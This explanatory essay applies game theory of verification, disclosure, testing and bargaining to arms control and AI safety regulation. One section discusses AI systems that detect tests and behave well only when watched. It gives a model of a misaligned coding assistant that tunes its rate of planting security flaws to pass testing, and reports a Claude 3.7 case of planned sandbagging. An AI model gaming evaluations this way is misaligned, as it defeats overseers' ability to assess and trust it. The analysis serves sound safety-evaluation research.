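Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report any serious violation. But civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, and only inspectors could have watched them closely enough to notice. Britain opposed such inspections because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. It had promised to protect France against a German attack, and inspectors would have shown the French how little this promise was worth.

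Coe and Vaynman compare failed Cold War negotiations with later ones that succeeded. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with inspections that the Soviet Union rejected and that American officials also privately disliked. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos, though not the missiles themselves, so the SALT I agreement of that year limited launchers and used no inspectors.

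In the early 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on banning medium-range missiles. The missiles were carried on vehicles, so satellites could not track them. The United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" and then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. A later proposal called for a sensor at the gate of a single Soviet factory. The sensor could distinguish a banned missile from a similar permitted one without revealing anything more about the permitted missile's design. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

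The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This makes the cases important, but it doesn't show that the same obstacle prevented agreement in most other disputes.

### Objections to the theory

Coe and Vaynman mention in their appendix that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States. This gave the Soviet government another reason to refuse the freeze, so better satellites may not have been decisive in its later acceptance of SALT I.

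Refusals of inspection are also hard to interpret. According to the appendix, the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, because it was confident that the Soviet Union would reject them and look bad. These proposals were cheap talk, so their rejection is weak evidence about whether a serious offer would have worked.

Other scholars have blamed domestic politics for most failures of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves disagreed mainly about how much monitoring was enough. If inspections had carried no risk, both governments could have accepted as much monitoring as the hawks wanted. This reply is convincing for American hawks, who feared Soviet cheating, but less so for the Soviet generals of the 1980s. According to the appendix, the political leadership decided that the generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence, and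 overruled them. The inspections had threatened the generals' careers more than the country's security, so their objections look like a matter of domestic politics.

Coe and Vaynman judge the severity of the conflict between transparency and security in this episode mainly by what officials said and wrote about it. But officials have reason to understate the risks of an agreement they want and to overstate the risks of one they oppose. A stronger test would estimate the risks before anyone knew whether the negotiations had succeeded.

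Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro have argued that no inspection could have proved that Iraq was not pursuing weapons. Coe and Vaynman answer that the Iraq Survey Group established this at modest cost. But the group worked after the invasion had toppled Saddam's government, and it could go where earlier inspectors could not. Its success shows that the facts were discoverable, but not that Saddam could have allowed a similar search and survived.

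A third party could in principle remove the problem by inspecting everything and reporting only whether the state had complied. It would help by keeping secrets, like the mediator between two hostile states. Coe and Vaynman accept this but point out that both sides would have to trust the third party, and the CIA's use of the UN teams in Iraq shows why they might not.

Machines may be easier to trust than human inspectors. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article on emerging technology, notes that Coe and Vaynman say little about how different methods of monitoring change the risks. It describes "information barriers", which let a sensor check a warhead while hiding its design, and zero-knowledge proofs, which can confirm that two objects are the same without revealing their physical characteristics. No device can help when the fact that proves compliance is the secret, as when inspectors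 need to know where a state's military bases are. The article also warns that technologies such as small satellites and artificial intelligence could make agreements harder to reach if they collect more information than the inspected state can control. The inspected state needs proof that a device records only what the two sides agreed, and the inspector may have to reveal how the device works to provide that proof.

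## Committing to a safety test and to publishing its result

A developer can test its own system and show the result without waiting for inspectors. It could falsely claim that the system is safe, but it cannot forge the test result.

### Why silence can give away a bad result

Suppose every developer has run a standard safety test, and each score is 30, 60 or 90 with equal probability. The regulator rates each system at the score it expects, and every developer wants a high rating. If nobody showed a score, every system would get the average, 60. A developer with a 90 would therefore show it. The remaining systems would then average 45, so a developer with a 60 would show its score too. Only developers with a 30 would stay silent, so the regulator would give their systems a 30.

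Economists call this process unravelling. In *Evidence Games* (2015), Hart, Kremer and Perry trace it to work by Grossman and Milgrom around 1981, in which a salesperson can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. The regulator needs to know that the developer has a test result, but it doesn't need the power to demand it.

Dye dropped this assumption in 1985. Hart and colleagues illustrate his idea with a professor negotiating a salary, and their numbers also work for safety tests. Suppose half of all developers have no test result, and their systems deserve a 60 on average. A quarter have a score of 90, which they show, and a quarter have a 30. If those with a 30 stay silent, the regulator can't distinguish them from developers with no result, so it rates both groups at (0.5 × 60 + 0.25 × 30)/0.75 = 50. Hiding a 30 therefore raises a developer's rating by 20, while developers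 with no result are rated 10 too low on average.

Hiding a bad result helps a developer even if untested developers are rare. If they made up only 1% of the total, a silent developer would get a rating of 30.6, slightly better than 30. But if the regulator could see who had run the test, for example because developers had to register tests in advance, a tested developer that stayed silent would again get 30. The regulator could therefore restart the unravelling without seeing any scores.

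Some developers might then avoid the test. In this example, a developer that doesn't know its score gets 60 on average if it tests and 60 if the regulator knows it hasn't tested, so it has no reason to pay for the test. This changes if the developer wants approval rather than a high rating, and if it can choose the test.

### A test designed to be passed

Suppose the developer and the regulator both think a system is safe with probability 0.3. The regulator approves it if the test result raises this probability to at least 0.5. Without a test, the regulator rejects the system, but with a perfect test it approves the system 30% of the time.

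The developer can do better with a less demanding test. Kamenica and Gentzkow found the best one in 2011, and *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) gives formulas for it. Safe systems always pass, and unsafe ones pass with probability 3/7. Out of 100 systems, all 30 safe ones pass and so do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A system that passes is therefore safe with probability 0.5, which is just enough for the regulator to approve it, and the developer wins approval 60% of the time. No test could do better, because at least half of the approved systems must be safe and this test already passes all the safe ones.

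If a correct approval is worth 1 to the regulator and a wrong one −1, the regulator's average payoff is 0, the same as if it rejected everything.

This result requires the developer to commit to both the design of the test and publishing its outcome. Forges points out that the model assumes a fully reliable test that the developer chooses before it knows whether the system is safe. If the developer could fake a pass, it always would, and the regulator would reject every system.

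Secretly repeating the test would also defeat its purpose. If the developer could run it twice and publish the better result, and errors were independent, an unsafe system would pass at least once 67% of the time. A system with a published pass would then have only a 39% chance of being safe, so the regulator would reject it. Being unable to hide a failure therefore raises the developer's chance of approval from zero to 60%.

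The regulator can also commit, for example to approving only systems that are at least 90% likely to be safe. The developer's best test now lets unsafe systems pass with probability 1/21. Out of 100 systems, the 30 safe ones and about 3 unsafe ones pass. The chance of approval falls to 1/3, but 90% of approved systems are safe, and the regulator's average payoff rises from 0 to about 0.27.

But the regulator would be tempted to lower its standard. If the developer presented a result that raised the probability of safety only to 0.6, approving the system would be worth 0.2 on average and rejecting it would be worth nothing, so a regulator deciding on this result alone would approve. A developer that foresaw this would return to the easier test. The announced standard is therefore cheap talk unless something binds the regulator to it.

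### Testing in stages

If perfect tests were free, the regulator should demand certainty. Henry and Ottaviani study what happens when they are not. In their model, the developer pays for tests that gradually raise or lower everyone's estimate of the probability that the system is safe. The results are public, and the developer can give up at any time. They compare three arrangements:

- The developer may apply for approval only once, and the regulator must accept or reject.
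- The regulator can always ask for more tests, and neither side can commit.
- The regulator commits to a standard before testing starts.

The table shows their model's results for a system that starts at 30%, in the limiting case where neither side loses anything from delay. Approval is worth 1 to the developer, and the regulator's payoffs are as before. The cost of testing is set so that a developer facing a 90% standard spends about 0.14 on average.

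| Arrangement | Chance of approval | Approved systems that are safe | Safe systems abandoned | Regulator's payoff | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One application | 56% | 50% | 6% | 0 | 0.47 |
| Regulator can always ask for more | 0% | – | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Regulator commits to 90% | 24% | 90% | 27% | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Regulator commits to 99% | 16% | 99% | 47% | 0.16 | 0.03 |

If the developer can apply only once, it stops testing as soon as the estimate reaches 50%. As the cost of testing approaches zero, its chance of approval approaches the 60% it would get with Kamenica and Gentzkow's test, even though it never committed to a test design. This requires only that results are public and that the developer cannot reapply.

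If the regulator can always ask for more tests, it does, because it doesn't pay for them. At 90% it would rather wait for 95%. The developer foresees this and doesn't start testing. When delay is harmful, the regulator is less demanding and the developer may run some tests, but the developer still gives up sooner than it would if there were only one application.

The regulator does best by committing to a standard of about 90%. A standard of 99% makes approvals more reliable, but developers then abandon too many safe systems. Henry and Ottaviani prove that the regulator's best commitment is more lenient than the standard it would apply if it couldn't commit, and that both sides gain from the commitment. Here the regulator is tempted to ask for more evidence, whereas with a single test it was tempted to relent. It needs to commit in both cases because the developer decides how much to test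 based on what it expects the regulator to do later.

Henry and Ottaviani match the three arrangements to the history of American drug regulation. In the early twentieth century, companies decided when to sell a drug, and doctors judged it on the available evidence. After a toxic medicine killed about 106 people, a 1938 law led to a system in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could ask for more data. After the thalidomide disaster, 1962 amendments let the FDA set standards before testing began.

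The developer prefers having only one application, and in the example this also produces the largest total payoff. Henry and Ottaviani show that this is generally true when testing is expensive enough. But the total includes the developer's full profit from an unsafe system, which in the example exactly cancels the regulator's loss. If unsafe systems did more harm than the regulator's payoff reflects, the ranking could reverse.

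A company may also want to bind itself to later tests. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* models a drug company that wants to keep its product on the market. The company gains by spreading its trials over time, and can gain more by handing them to a third party, because this commits it to future testing.

### When the regulator gains nothing by committing

The approval standard mattered because it changed which tests the developer ran. Suppose instead that the results already exist and the developer decides only whether to show them, as in Dye's case. Could the regulator learn more by committing to a rating policy in advance?

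To get a developer to show a 30, the regulator would have to rate that score at least as highly as silence. But it wants to know about the 30 only so that it can rate the system lower. The best it can do is give both groups a 50, as it does without commitment. Hart and colleagues prove that this holds for a broad class of problems.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, extend the result to several parties, such as university departments that compete for one new post. Their argument concerns parties that the decision-maker treats alike because it cannot tell them apart. A party better than the group's average would like to prove it, so if it hasn't, it must lack the evidence, and no promise can create that evidence. A party worse than average may be hiding evidence, but the decision-maker wants that evidence only to give the party less, and would have to reward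 the party for revealing it.

For the same reason, the regulator should not promise to ignore silence. If it rated every silent developer at 60, it would be fair to developers without a result but would overrate those hiding a 30. Its average squared error would rise from 150 to 225. Hart and colleagues similarly argue that courts should be allowed to hold a defendant's silence against him.

Their theorem requires every developer to want the highest possible rating, whatever its result. A change to the example shows why. Half of all developers have no result and deserve a 60, and the other half have a score of 30. Those with a 30 now want a rating as close as possible to 50, perhaps because a higher one would bring duties they couldn't meet. Without commitment, the developers with a 30 all stay silent and the regulator rates everyone at 45, which is closer to 50 than the 30 they would get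 by showing their score.

Suppose the regulator commits to a rating of 30 for developers that show a score of 30, and a rating of 70 for those that stay silent. A developer with a 30 wants a rating of 50, which is 20 away from either, so it is willing to show its result. The regulator's average squared error falls from 225 to 50. But the regulator now knows that silent developers deserve a 60, so it has to be bound to give them the 70. Binding arbitration helped for the same reason in the model of the regulator and the developer, because developers with different systems wanted different amounts of testing.

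Ben-Porath and colleagues allow parties to have opposite preferences, as when some employees want a task and others want to avoid it, but they don't allow for developers that want something in between. Both results also assume that a party can show all its evidence. Hart and colleagues add a slight preference for telling the whole truth, which rules out equilibria in which the regulator ignores a good score because it suspects that the developer is hiding a bad one. If the regulator did suspect this, an announced policy might help after all.

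The theorems therefore have little bearing on a regulator whose decisions affect which tests developers run. They also don't all apply when the decision-maker must spend resources to discover the truth, as Ben-Porath and colleagues point out. The inspector is in this position and gained a great deal by committing to random visits.

### When the tested system can recognise a test

Some systems behave differently when they are being tested, a possibility the discussion so far has left out. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode until the test was over. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that advanced AI systems might do something similar without anyone having programmed them to.

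In their example, a company gives an AI coding assistant 1,000 tests and, if it finds no deliberate security flaws, uses the assistant 10,000 times. There is initially a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would rather insert flaws. If a misaligned assistant inserted flaws 1% of the time regardless of the circumstances, it would almost certainly fail the tests. After a clean run, the odds that the assistant was misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000.

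But if a misaligned system can tell tests from real use, it will behave well in every test. The chance that the tested system is misaligned then stays at 50%, however many tests it passes.

If the system cannot tell tests from real use, it has to insert flaws at the same rate in both. A higher rate does more damage if the company uses the system, but makes the system more likely to fail the tests. The rate that maximizes expected damage is 1 in 1,001. A misaligned system that chooses this rate has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it inserts about ten flaws in 10,000 uses. A clean run lowers the probability that the system is misaligned from 50% to 27%. With ten times as many tests, a misaligned system would lower its rate and still pass 37% of the time, but it would insert only about one flaw in 10,000 uses.

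This benefit disappears if real use often contains a sign that never occurs in a test. The system can then behave well until it sees the sign, and extra tests won't expose it. The system may also find harmful actions that the company doesn't recognise as harmful. The company could keep checking the system at random during real use, but this would help only if the system couldn't recognise those checks.

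Kovařík and colleagues describe an early example involving Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The model was told that a high score in biology would prevent its release, and it planned to give some wrong answers. It then reasoned that this might be a test of its honesty and answered correctly. The example shows that a model could take the purpose of a test into account. It does not show that the model had a lasting aim of its own, as the misaligned system in the calculations does.

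Kamenica and Gentzkow's test persuades the regulator because safe and unsafe systems pass at known rates. If an unsafe system can choose when to pass, those rates are no longer known, which undermines the developer's commitment to publish. The regulator may then learn very little from the result, even if the developer is honest and the result is authentic.

### An adviser that cannot commit to silence

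Disclosure can also harm the party it is meant to help. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples in which an AI tries to help a defender against an attacker. The AI knows something that the attacker doesn't, and the attacker knows this.

In the first, the AI can talk to the defender privately. There are two equally likely situations, and the defender can guess which one holds or decline to guess. Without the AI, a wrong guess would lower the defender's payoff so much that the defender declines, and the attacker's best response leaves the defender with a payoff of 3. The AI will always reveal the situation, because a correct guess is worth 1 more to the defender whatever the attacker does. But the attacker foresees this and changes its move, so the defender gets only 2.

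In the second example, the AI can speak only in public, but it can prove what it says. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker chooses how to attack (the defender's payoff comes first):

| Attack | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Minor | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| None | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker doesn't know whether the defender is strong or weak. A minor attack gives it the best average payoff, 1.5, and the defender gets 2. If the AI sees that the defender is strong, it will prove it, because the attacker will then stay away. If the AI stays silent, the attacker therefore infers that the defender is weak, as in the unravelling of test scores, and launches a major attack. With the AI, the defender gets 3 half the time and −10 half the time, for an average of −3.5.

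The defender would be better off if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing. Mattsson and colleagues note that a promise alone would not be credible, because the AI would want to break it if it learned that the defender was strong. They built both examples to prove that such harm is possible, so the examples don't show how common it is.

In the second example, a vague report would be even better than silence. Under the policy given by Kamenica and Gentzkow's method, the AI sends a reassuring message with probability 80% if the defender is strong and 40% if it is weak, and otherwise sends a cautious one. After the reassuring message, the defender is strong with probability 2/3, which is just high enough to keep the attacker away. After the cautious one, the probability is 1/4, just high enough to limit the attacker to a minor attack. The defender's average payoff rises to 2.6. But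 the AI would have to be bound to this policy too, since after learning the defender's strength it would always prefer to send the reassuring message.

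## Why parties choose a vote, a lottery or an arbitrator over bargaining

Inspectors, regulators and developers gained by binding themselves to their own plans. Two rivals can instead agree to let a vote, a lottery or an arbitrator settle their dispute, giving up the chance to win more by bargaining. This makes sense if they expect bargaining to waste much of what is at stake.

### When neither side knows what the other would accept

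Suppose A wants to send its own engineers to test B's system and is willing to pay for access. The test is worth v to A and costs B an amount c in time and exposed secrets. Each company knows only its own figure, and each figure is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $12 million. The test is worthwhile whenever v is greater than c.

Both companies name a price at the same moment. If A's offer is at least as high as B's demand, the test goes ahead at the average of the two. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) describes an equilibrium of this game found by Chatterjee and Samuelson. With these numbers, A offers ⅔v + 1 if the test is worth v to it, and B demands ⅔c + 3 if the test costs it c. If the test is worth 8 to A and costs B 6, A offers about 6.3 and B demands 7. The test doesn't go ahead, although any price between 6 and 8 would leave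 both better off.

Each side shades its price because it gets better terms in every deal that still happens, and the deals it loses offered little gain. The test takes place only if v exceeds c by at least 3, so about 44% of worthwhile tests never happen. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that in this example no other form of bargaining produces a larger average total gain if either side can refuse to take part.

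They also prove that if the two ranges overlap and every value within them is possible, no procedure without an outside subsidy can bring about every worthwhile deal and no others. To remove the incentive to shade, A could pay the cost that B reports, and B could receive the value that A reports. Neither company's report would then affect its own price. But in the example A would pay 6 and B would receive 8, so an outsider would have to add 2. Averaged over all possible values, the subsidy would equal the two companies' combined gain from testing, and no smaller subsidy would work.

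The companies could avoid shading by fixing the price at 6 in advance and letting each side say only yes or no. Honesty would then be best for both. The average total gain would be 1.5, compared with 1.69 in the best bargaining equilibrium and 2 if every worthwhile test took place. But the same bargaining game has another equilibrium in which A always offers 0, B always demands 12, and no test ever happens, so the gain is 0.

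The companies can do better still by committing to a procedure before they learn their own figures. Myerson and Satterthwaite credit d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet with showing that such a procedure can achieve every worthwhile deal without a subsidy. If it treats both companies alike, each expects to gain 1 when it signs. But 41% of the time, A then learns that the test is worth less than about 4.9 to it, so it expects to lose by taking part and would like to leave.

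The general result doesn't hold if only a few values are possible. For example, if B's cost is either 1 or 4 and the value to A is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile deal. The article *Efficient Bilateral Trade* adds that the losses disappear as the number of buyers and sellers grows. It also cites McAfee's finding that two parties with large expected gains can sometimes trade efficiently if an uninformed third party covers any gap between payments.

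Where the theorem does hold, the failures may favour the status quo. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, study parties who privately know how much they would gain or lose from a change. If these amounts are uniformly distributed, even the most efficient procedure is biased towards leaving things as they are. In a negotiation that starts without inspections, this bias would lead to too few inspections.

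### When both sides commit to a demand

Bargaining can also fail when both sides know each other's payoffs. Schelling gave the example of crossed letters but didn't explain why two bargainers would risk committing to incompatible demands. Crawford gave an explanation in 1982, in a model where attempts at commitment sometimes fail.

Suppose A and B are dividing 10 and would split it equally if neither were committed. Each can publicly commit to demanding any share, and each commitment holds with probability 40%. If only one commitment holds, the other side gives in. If both hold and the demands add up to more than 10, both get nothing.

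If both companies demanded 5, each would be sure of 5. But if one demanded all 10 instead, it would get 10 whenever its own commitment held and its rival's failed, and 5 whenever its own failed, for an average of 5.4. Each company therefore has a reason to raise its demand, and in equilibrium both demand everything. They end up with nothing 16% of the time, and each gets 4.2 on average.

If commitments held 90% of the time, demanding everything from a rival that demanded 5 would lead to deadlock too often to be worthwhile. The equal split would therefore be an equilibrium if committing were free. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) reports a 2008 finding by Ellingsen and Miettinen that a small cost of commitment can make failure much more likely. In the example, a company whose rival demands 5 will get 5 anyway, so it saves the cost by not committing.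 Its rival can then safely demand everything, which gives the first company a reason to do the same. When both demand everything, both commitments hold 81% of the time, and in those cases neither company gets anything.

### A coin toss between two test standards

In some disputes, the parties have nothing to divide. Suppose A and B both want a common test standard, and each has written one. Each gets a payoff of 10 if both adopt its own standard and 6 if both adopt the other's, and they can't pay each other. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) points out that standards bodies discourage such payments, partly because they might break antitrust law and partly because firms might submit weak proposals in the hope that a rival would pay them to withdraw.

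The dispute then becomes a war of attrition. Suppose each company loses 1 for every month of waiting. Holding out for another month brings a gain of 4 if the rival gives in, so it is worthwhile only if the rival gives in often enough. In the symmetric equilibrium, each company gives in at a rate of one quarter per month, which makes the other indifferent between waiting and conceding. The contest lasts two months on average. Each company gets an average of 8 from the adopted standard and loses 2 by waiting, which leaves 6, the same as it could have had by giving in on the first day.

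Reducing the loss from waiting doesn't help the companies. If each month of delay lowered a company's payoff by only ½, each would give in at half the rate, the contest would last four months on average, and each company's expected payoff would still be 6.

An immediate coin toss gives each company 8 on average. The companies can run it themselves as a jointly controlled lottery. The loser has little reason to defy the result, because accepting the other standard yields 6 and a new contest would yield no more. Farrell and Saloner (1988), who first modeled agreement on standards as a war of attrition, also found that an immediate random choice does better when the two sides are alike.

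The sides may not see themselves as alike. The same contest has an equilibrium in which B gives in at once because it is sure that A never will. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that IBM may once have been in A's position in the computer industry. A company that expects to win this way would refuse the toss because it would get 10 without it.

### When waiting selects the better standard

The calculation above assumes that the two standards are equally good. Farrell and Simcoe let them differ in quality, and each side knows only the quality of its own. A company with a poor standard gives in early because it has less to gain by winning and also benefits if the better standard wins. In the symmetric equilibrium, the better standard therefore always wins, whereas a coin toss picks the worse one half the time.

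To compare the methods, suppose the quality of each standard is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, with an average of 1. Each company's payoff is proportional to the quality of the standard they adopt, and shrinks by a fixed percentage for each month of delay. The table shows each company's expected payoff before it learns the quality of its own standard.

| Payoffs from an average standard (own, other's) | Immediate toss | Waiting until one side gives in | Waiting, then a toss at the best time |
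|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| 14, 2 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 8.3 |

With payoffs of 10 and 6, waiting is better than an immediate coin toss because the benefit of a better choice outweighs the delay. With payoffs of 14 and 2, each side cares so much about winning that the loss from the delay exceeds that benefit.

The last column requires a neutral participant who knows nothing about the quality of either standard and only decides when to toss the coin. When the payoffs are 10 and 6, the best time to toss it is when companies with the worst 43% of standards would have given in. By then, delay has reduced the value by about 13%. If two companies are still holding out, both have fairly good standards, and finding out which is better would take too long.

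Companies with poor standards still give in early, even when they expect this toss. The last to concede before the toss is a company whose standard has a quality of 0.86. It would get 8.6 from winning. It would also get an average of 8.6 from losing, because the standards of rivals still holding out have an average quality of 1.43. The toss is therefore worth no more to it than giving in, and companies with worse standards would rather lose.

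Farrell and Simcoe mention a few ways to break a deadlock. A neutral committee member could hold the deciding vote, a government agency could set a deadline, or a large customer could pick a standard. They think this kind of intervention may be easier to accept than an openly random decision, which might make companies less willing to adopt the result.

Companies that already know they have an excellent standard want the coin toss to come later than companies with a mediocre one do, so the two sides will find it easier to agree on the timing before they write their proposals. Farrell and Simcoe find that an immediate toss leads companies to write better proposals than a war of attrition does. A company gains from improving its standard only if that standard wins. It wins half the time under either method, but in a war of attrition it has to wait for its reward. With payoffs of 10 and 6, raising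 quality by a small amount brings a company 5 times that amount under an immediate toss and 4.4 times in a war of attrition. This assumes that both companies are serious contenders, and a standing promise to toss a coin could attract poor proposals from companies that would otherwise not have taken part.

The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, reported in 1991 that a standard took 87 months on average to develop. In the model, willingness to wait through such delays depends only on the quality of the standard. If a large company can wait longer because of its size, the war of attrition will favour its standard whether or not it is the better one.

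### Why one veto too many can cause delay

With more than two parties, the obvious fixed procedure is a vote, and the parties have to decide how many votes a proposal needs. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described the trade-off in the 1960s. A larger required majority reduces the risk that a decision harms someone who opposed it, which they called an external cost, but it takes more time and effort to assemble, which they called the decision cost.

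Miettinen and Vanberg explain why decision costs might rise with the required majority, even when all parties know each other's payoffs. In their model, bargaining takes place in rounds:

1. Each party publicly announces the smallest share it will accept. The commitment lasts for one round and holds with a given probability, here 40%. Otherwise the party finds an excuse to retreat.
2. One party, drawn at random, proposes a division. Its own commitment does not bind it.
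3. The others vote. If the proposal fails, a new round begins, and what they are dividing is worth less, here by 10%.

Suppose three parties must agree unanimously on how to divide 100. In equilibrium, each announces that it will accept no less than about 41. If only one of the two voters' commitments holds, the proposer gives that voter about 41 and the other about 29, and keeps about 29. A party that waits for the next round can also expect about 29, so the proposer is just willing to make this offer. If both commitments hold, the proposer would keep only about 18, so it prefers to wait.

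Either voter could prevent the delay by demanding less, but it would have to lower its demand to 29, and it can get that much without any commitment. So neither voter lowers its demand.

If only two votes out of three are needed, the proposer casts one itself and needs only one more, so it picks the voter that demands less. A party that demands 41 gets nothing if the other voter demands 40, so each undercuts the other until neither demands more than the 30 it can now expect from waiting, and the first proposal passes.

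The same competition works in larger groups. Miettinen and Vanberg prove that unanimity always allows an inefficient equilibrium with delay, while every equilibrium is efficient under any smaller majority. Even requiring all votes but one removes the delay, because no single party can then block an agreement. The next table shows the outcome under unanimity, with the same 40% and 10%.

| Parties | Chance of agreement in a round | Average number of rounds | Value left at agreement |
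|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84% | 1.2 | 98% |
| 5 | 48% | 2.1 | 90% |
| 10 | 7% | 14 | 43% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 1,200 | 1% |

With these numbers, every equilibrium under unanimity involves some delay. If commitments held 90% of the time, an efficient equilibrium with moderate demands would also exist, but only for groups of up to eight. If the parties meet so often that the next round follows almost immediately, an efficient equilibrium always exists, though they may still end up in an inefficient one.

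Miettinen and Vanberg have in mind bodies such as the European Union and the World Trade Organization (WTO). In December 2002, the WTO missed a deadline on intellectual property rules because a single member blocked consensus. Miettinen and Vanberg suggest that governments unwilling to accept ordinary majority voting might accept an all-but-one rule, which would rarely override anyone.

The proof assumes that the parties' strategies do not depend on what happened in earlier rounds, and its definition of efficiency ignores how the parties divide the value. When a proposal needs two votes out of three, the proposer keeps 70, its partner gets 30 and the third party gets nothing. Each party expects 33 on average beforehand, but a government that could not survive getting nothing might prefer a unanimity rule despite its delays.

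Their model also assumes that an early agreement is always better. Eraslan and Merlo showed in 2002 that if the value of an agreement changes over time, a proposer may do better by winning a bare majority's support for a poor agreement today than by waiting for a good one. Unanimity prevents this, because the proposer would have to compensate everyone for giving up the better agreement.

### Choosing who may propose

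A majority can also reduce uncertainty by deciding in advance who may make proposals. In *Procedural Choice in Majoritarian Organizations*, Diermeier, Prato and Vlaicu (2012) ask why legislatures usually give a few people most of the power to propose when they could give every member an equal share.

Their five-member example also applies to a committee deciding how many days of safety tests to require. The members want 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 days, and each member's loss is the square of the difference between its preferred number and the result. A randomly chosen member makes a proposal, which needs three votes to pass. If it fails, there is a 75% chance that the talks end and the requirement becomes either 10 or 50 days, both 20 days from the middle. Otherwise, the members try again.

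The middle member, who wants 30 days, has the deciding vote, but it will accept almost any proposal to avoid the risk of ending with 10 or 50. If every member has the same chance to propose, the result is 11, 20, 30, 40 or 49 days, and the middle member's average loss is about 178. If the committee lets only the member who wants 40 days propose, the result is always 40 and the middle member's loss is 100. The middle member therefore does better with a predictable result that is 10 days too high than when the proposer is chosen at random.

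Diermeier and colleagues prove that, before members know who will choose the procedure, they all gain from restricting the right to propose in this way. Someone who dislikes the chosen member can later call for a change, but a majority may refuse. In the example, the middle member would face an average loss of at least 104 if the committee reopened the question, because a more extreme member might get to choose the new procedure. It therefore keeps a biased chair that it could vote out at any time. The argument depends on members disliking uncertainty. If a member's loss were just the distance in days, the middle member would lose 10 with the biased chair and about 11.1 without one, so it would gain much less from keeping the chair.

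### Strong minorities and the right to leave

A vote counts how many members favour a proposal but not how much they care. Suppose two companies would each gain 1 from a proposal and a third would lose 5. The proposal passes by two votes to one, and the group as a whole loses 3.

The third company could pay the other two to drop the proposal. But they would then have to bargain over the payment, and if the third company didn't know how much the proposal was worth to the other two, they would overstate it. A group that votes on many questions could instead use the economist Alessandra Casella's storable votes, which members can save for the decisions that matter most to them.

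A unanimity rule would protect the third company, but it would also let a company that would lose 1 block a proposal that would bring the others 5 each. Kwiek, Marreiros and Vlassopoulos (2019), in *Voting as a War of Attrition*, study a rule under which members lose something by maintaining such a veto. A committee chooses between two alternatives, and each member starts by supporting the one they prefer. The longer members wait before withdrawing, the more they lose. The committee adopts an alternative once the number of members opposing it falls below a set threshold. Members who care more will wait longer, so a minority with strong preferences can defeat a majority that cares less.

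In the researchers' main example, two members of a committee of three favour one alternative and one favours the other. Most members care little about the result, but a few care a lot. A simple majority vote produces an average benefit of 25.7 for those who get their way. If a single member can block the decision by waiting, the theory predicts a benefit of 30.0, close to the 30.2 that a perfectly informed planner could achieve. But the members lose 7.7 by waiting, which leaves 22.3, less than under the majority vote. In the researchers' laboratory experiments, committees also lost more through delay than they gained from better decisions.

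Waiting is therefore a poor way to decide a matter that concerns only the people who wait, but it makes more sense when a few negotiators bear the delay and many others live with the decision. Kwiek and colleagues give the example of a papal election, where the cardinals' discomfort matters little compared with the choice of pope. Kwiek (2014), in *Conclave*, finds that voting rules of this kind can be efficient when they require just short of unanimity, even where requiring unanimity is not. The best requirement is stricter when many voters hardly care and a few care intensely.

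Voting poses a further problem for sovereign states, since an outvoted government can leave or refuse to comply. Farrell and Simcoe cite Maggi and Morelli's (2006) result that unanimity may be the best voting rule among those that need no outside enforcement.

In a simple example, three states vote at regular intervals on new proposals. Each proposal brings each state either a gain of 1 or a loss of 1, with equal probability and independently of the other states. Under majority rule, a state gains from a passed proposal in 3/8 of cases and loses in 1/8, for an average gain of 1/4 per vote. Under unanimity, a proposal passes only if it helps all three states, and the average gain is 1/8. All three states are therefore better off with majority rule if everyone obeys it.

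A state that has just lost a vote must accept a loss of 1 now to keep an average gain of ¼ from every later vote. It will comply only if it values each vote at least 80% as much as the one before. If it would lose 5 instead of 1, that threshold rises to 95%. Under unanimity, no state has to accept a loss, so the rule works however little the states care about the future. The states could also vote by majority only on minor questions, such as the schedule of inspections, and keep the veto for questions on which a defeat would be worse than leaving.

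### What a refusal reveals

Parties may reject a procedure that looks better than bargaining for everyone, because refusing it reveals something about the party that refuses. Suppose that, in the dispute over test standards, A is either patient or hurried, and only A knows which. B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is patient. Someone proposes a coin toss, worth 8 to each side.

If A refuses, they are deadlocked for a year. The year costs a patient A 1, a hurried A 3 and B 1. After that, B either adopts A's standard, which leaves B with 5, or continues to hold out. By holding out, B would get 9 from a hurried A, which would soon give in, but only 2 from a patient one. B should therefore give in if it thinks the chance that A is patient is more than 57%. A's payoff from refusing depends on what B concludes:

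| | A accepts the toss | A refuses, B's estimate stays at 30% | A refuses, B concludes that A is patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Hurried A | 8 | 3 | 7 |

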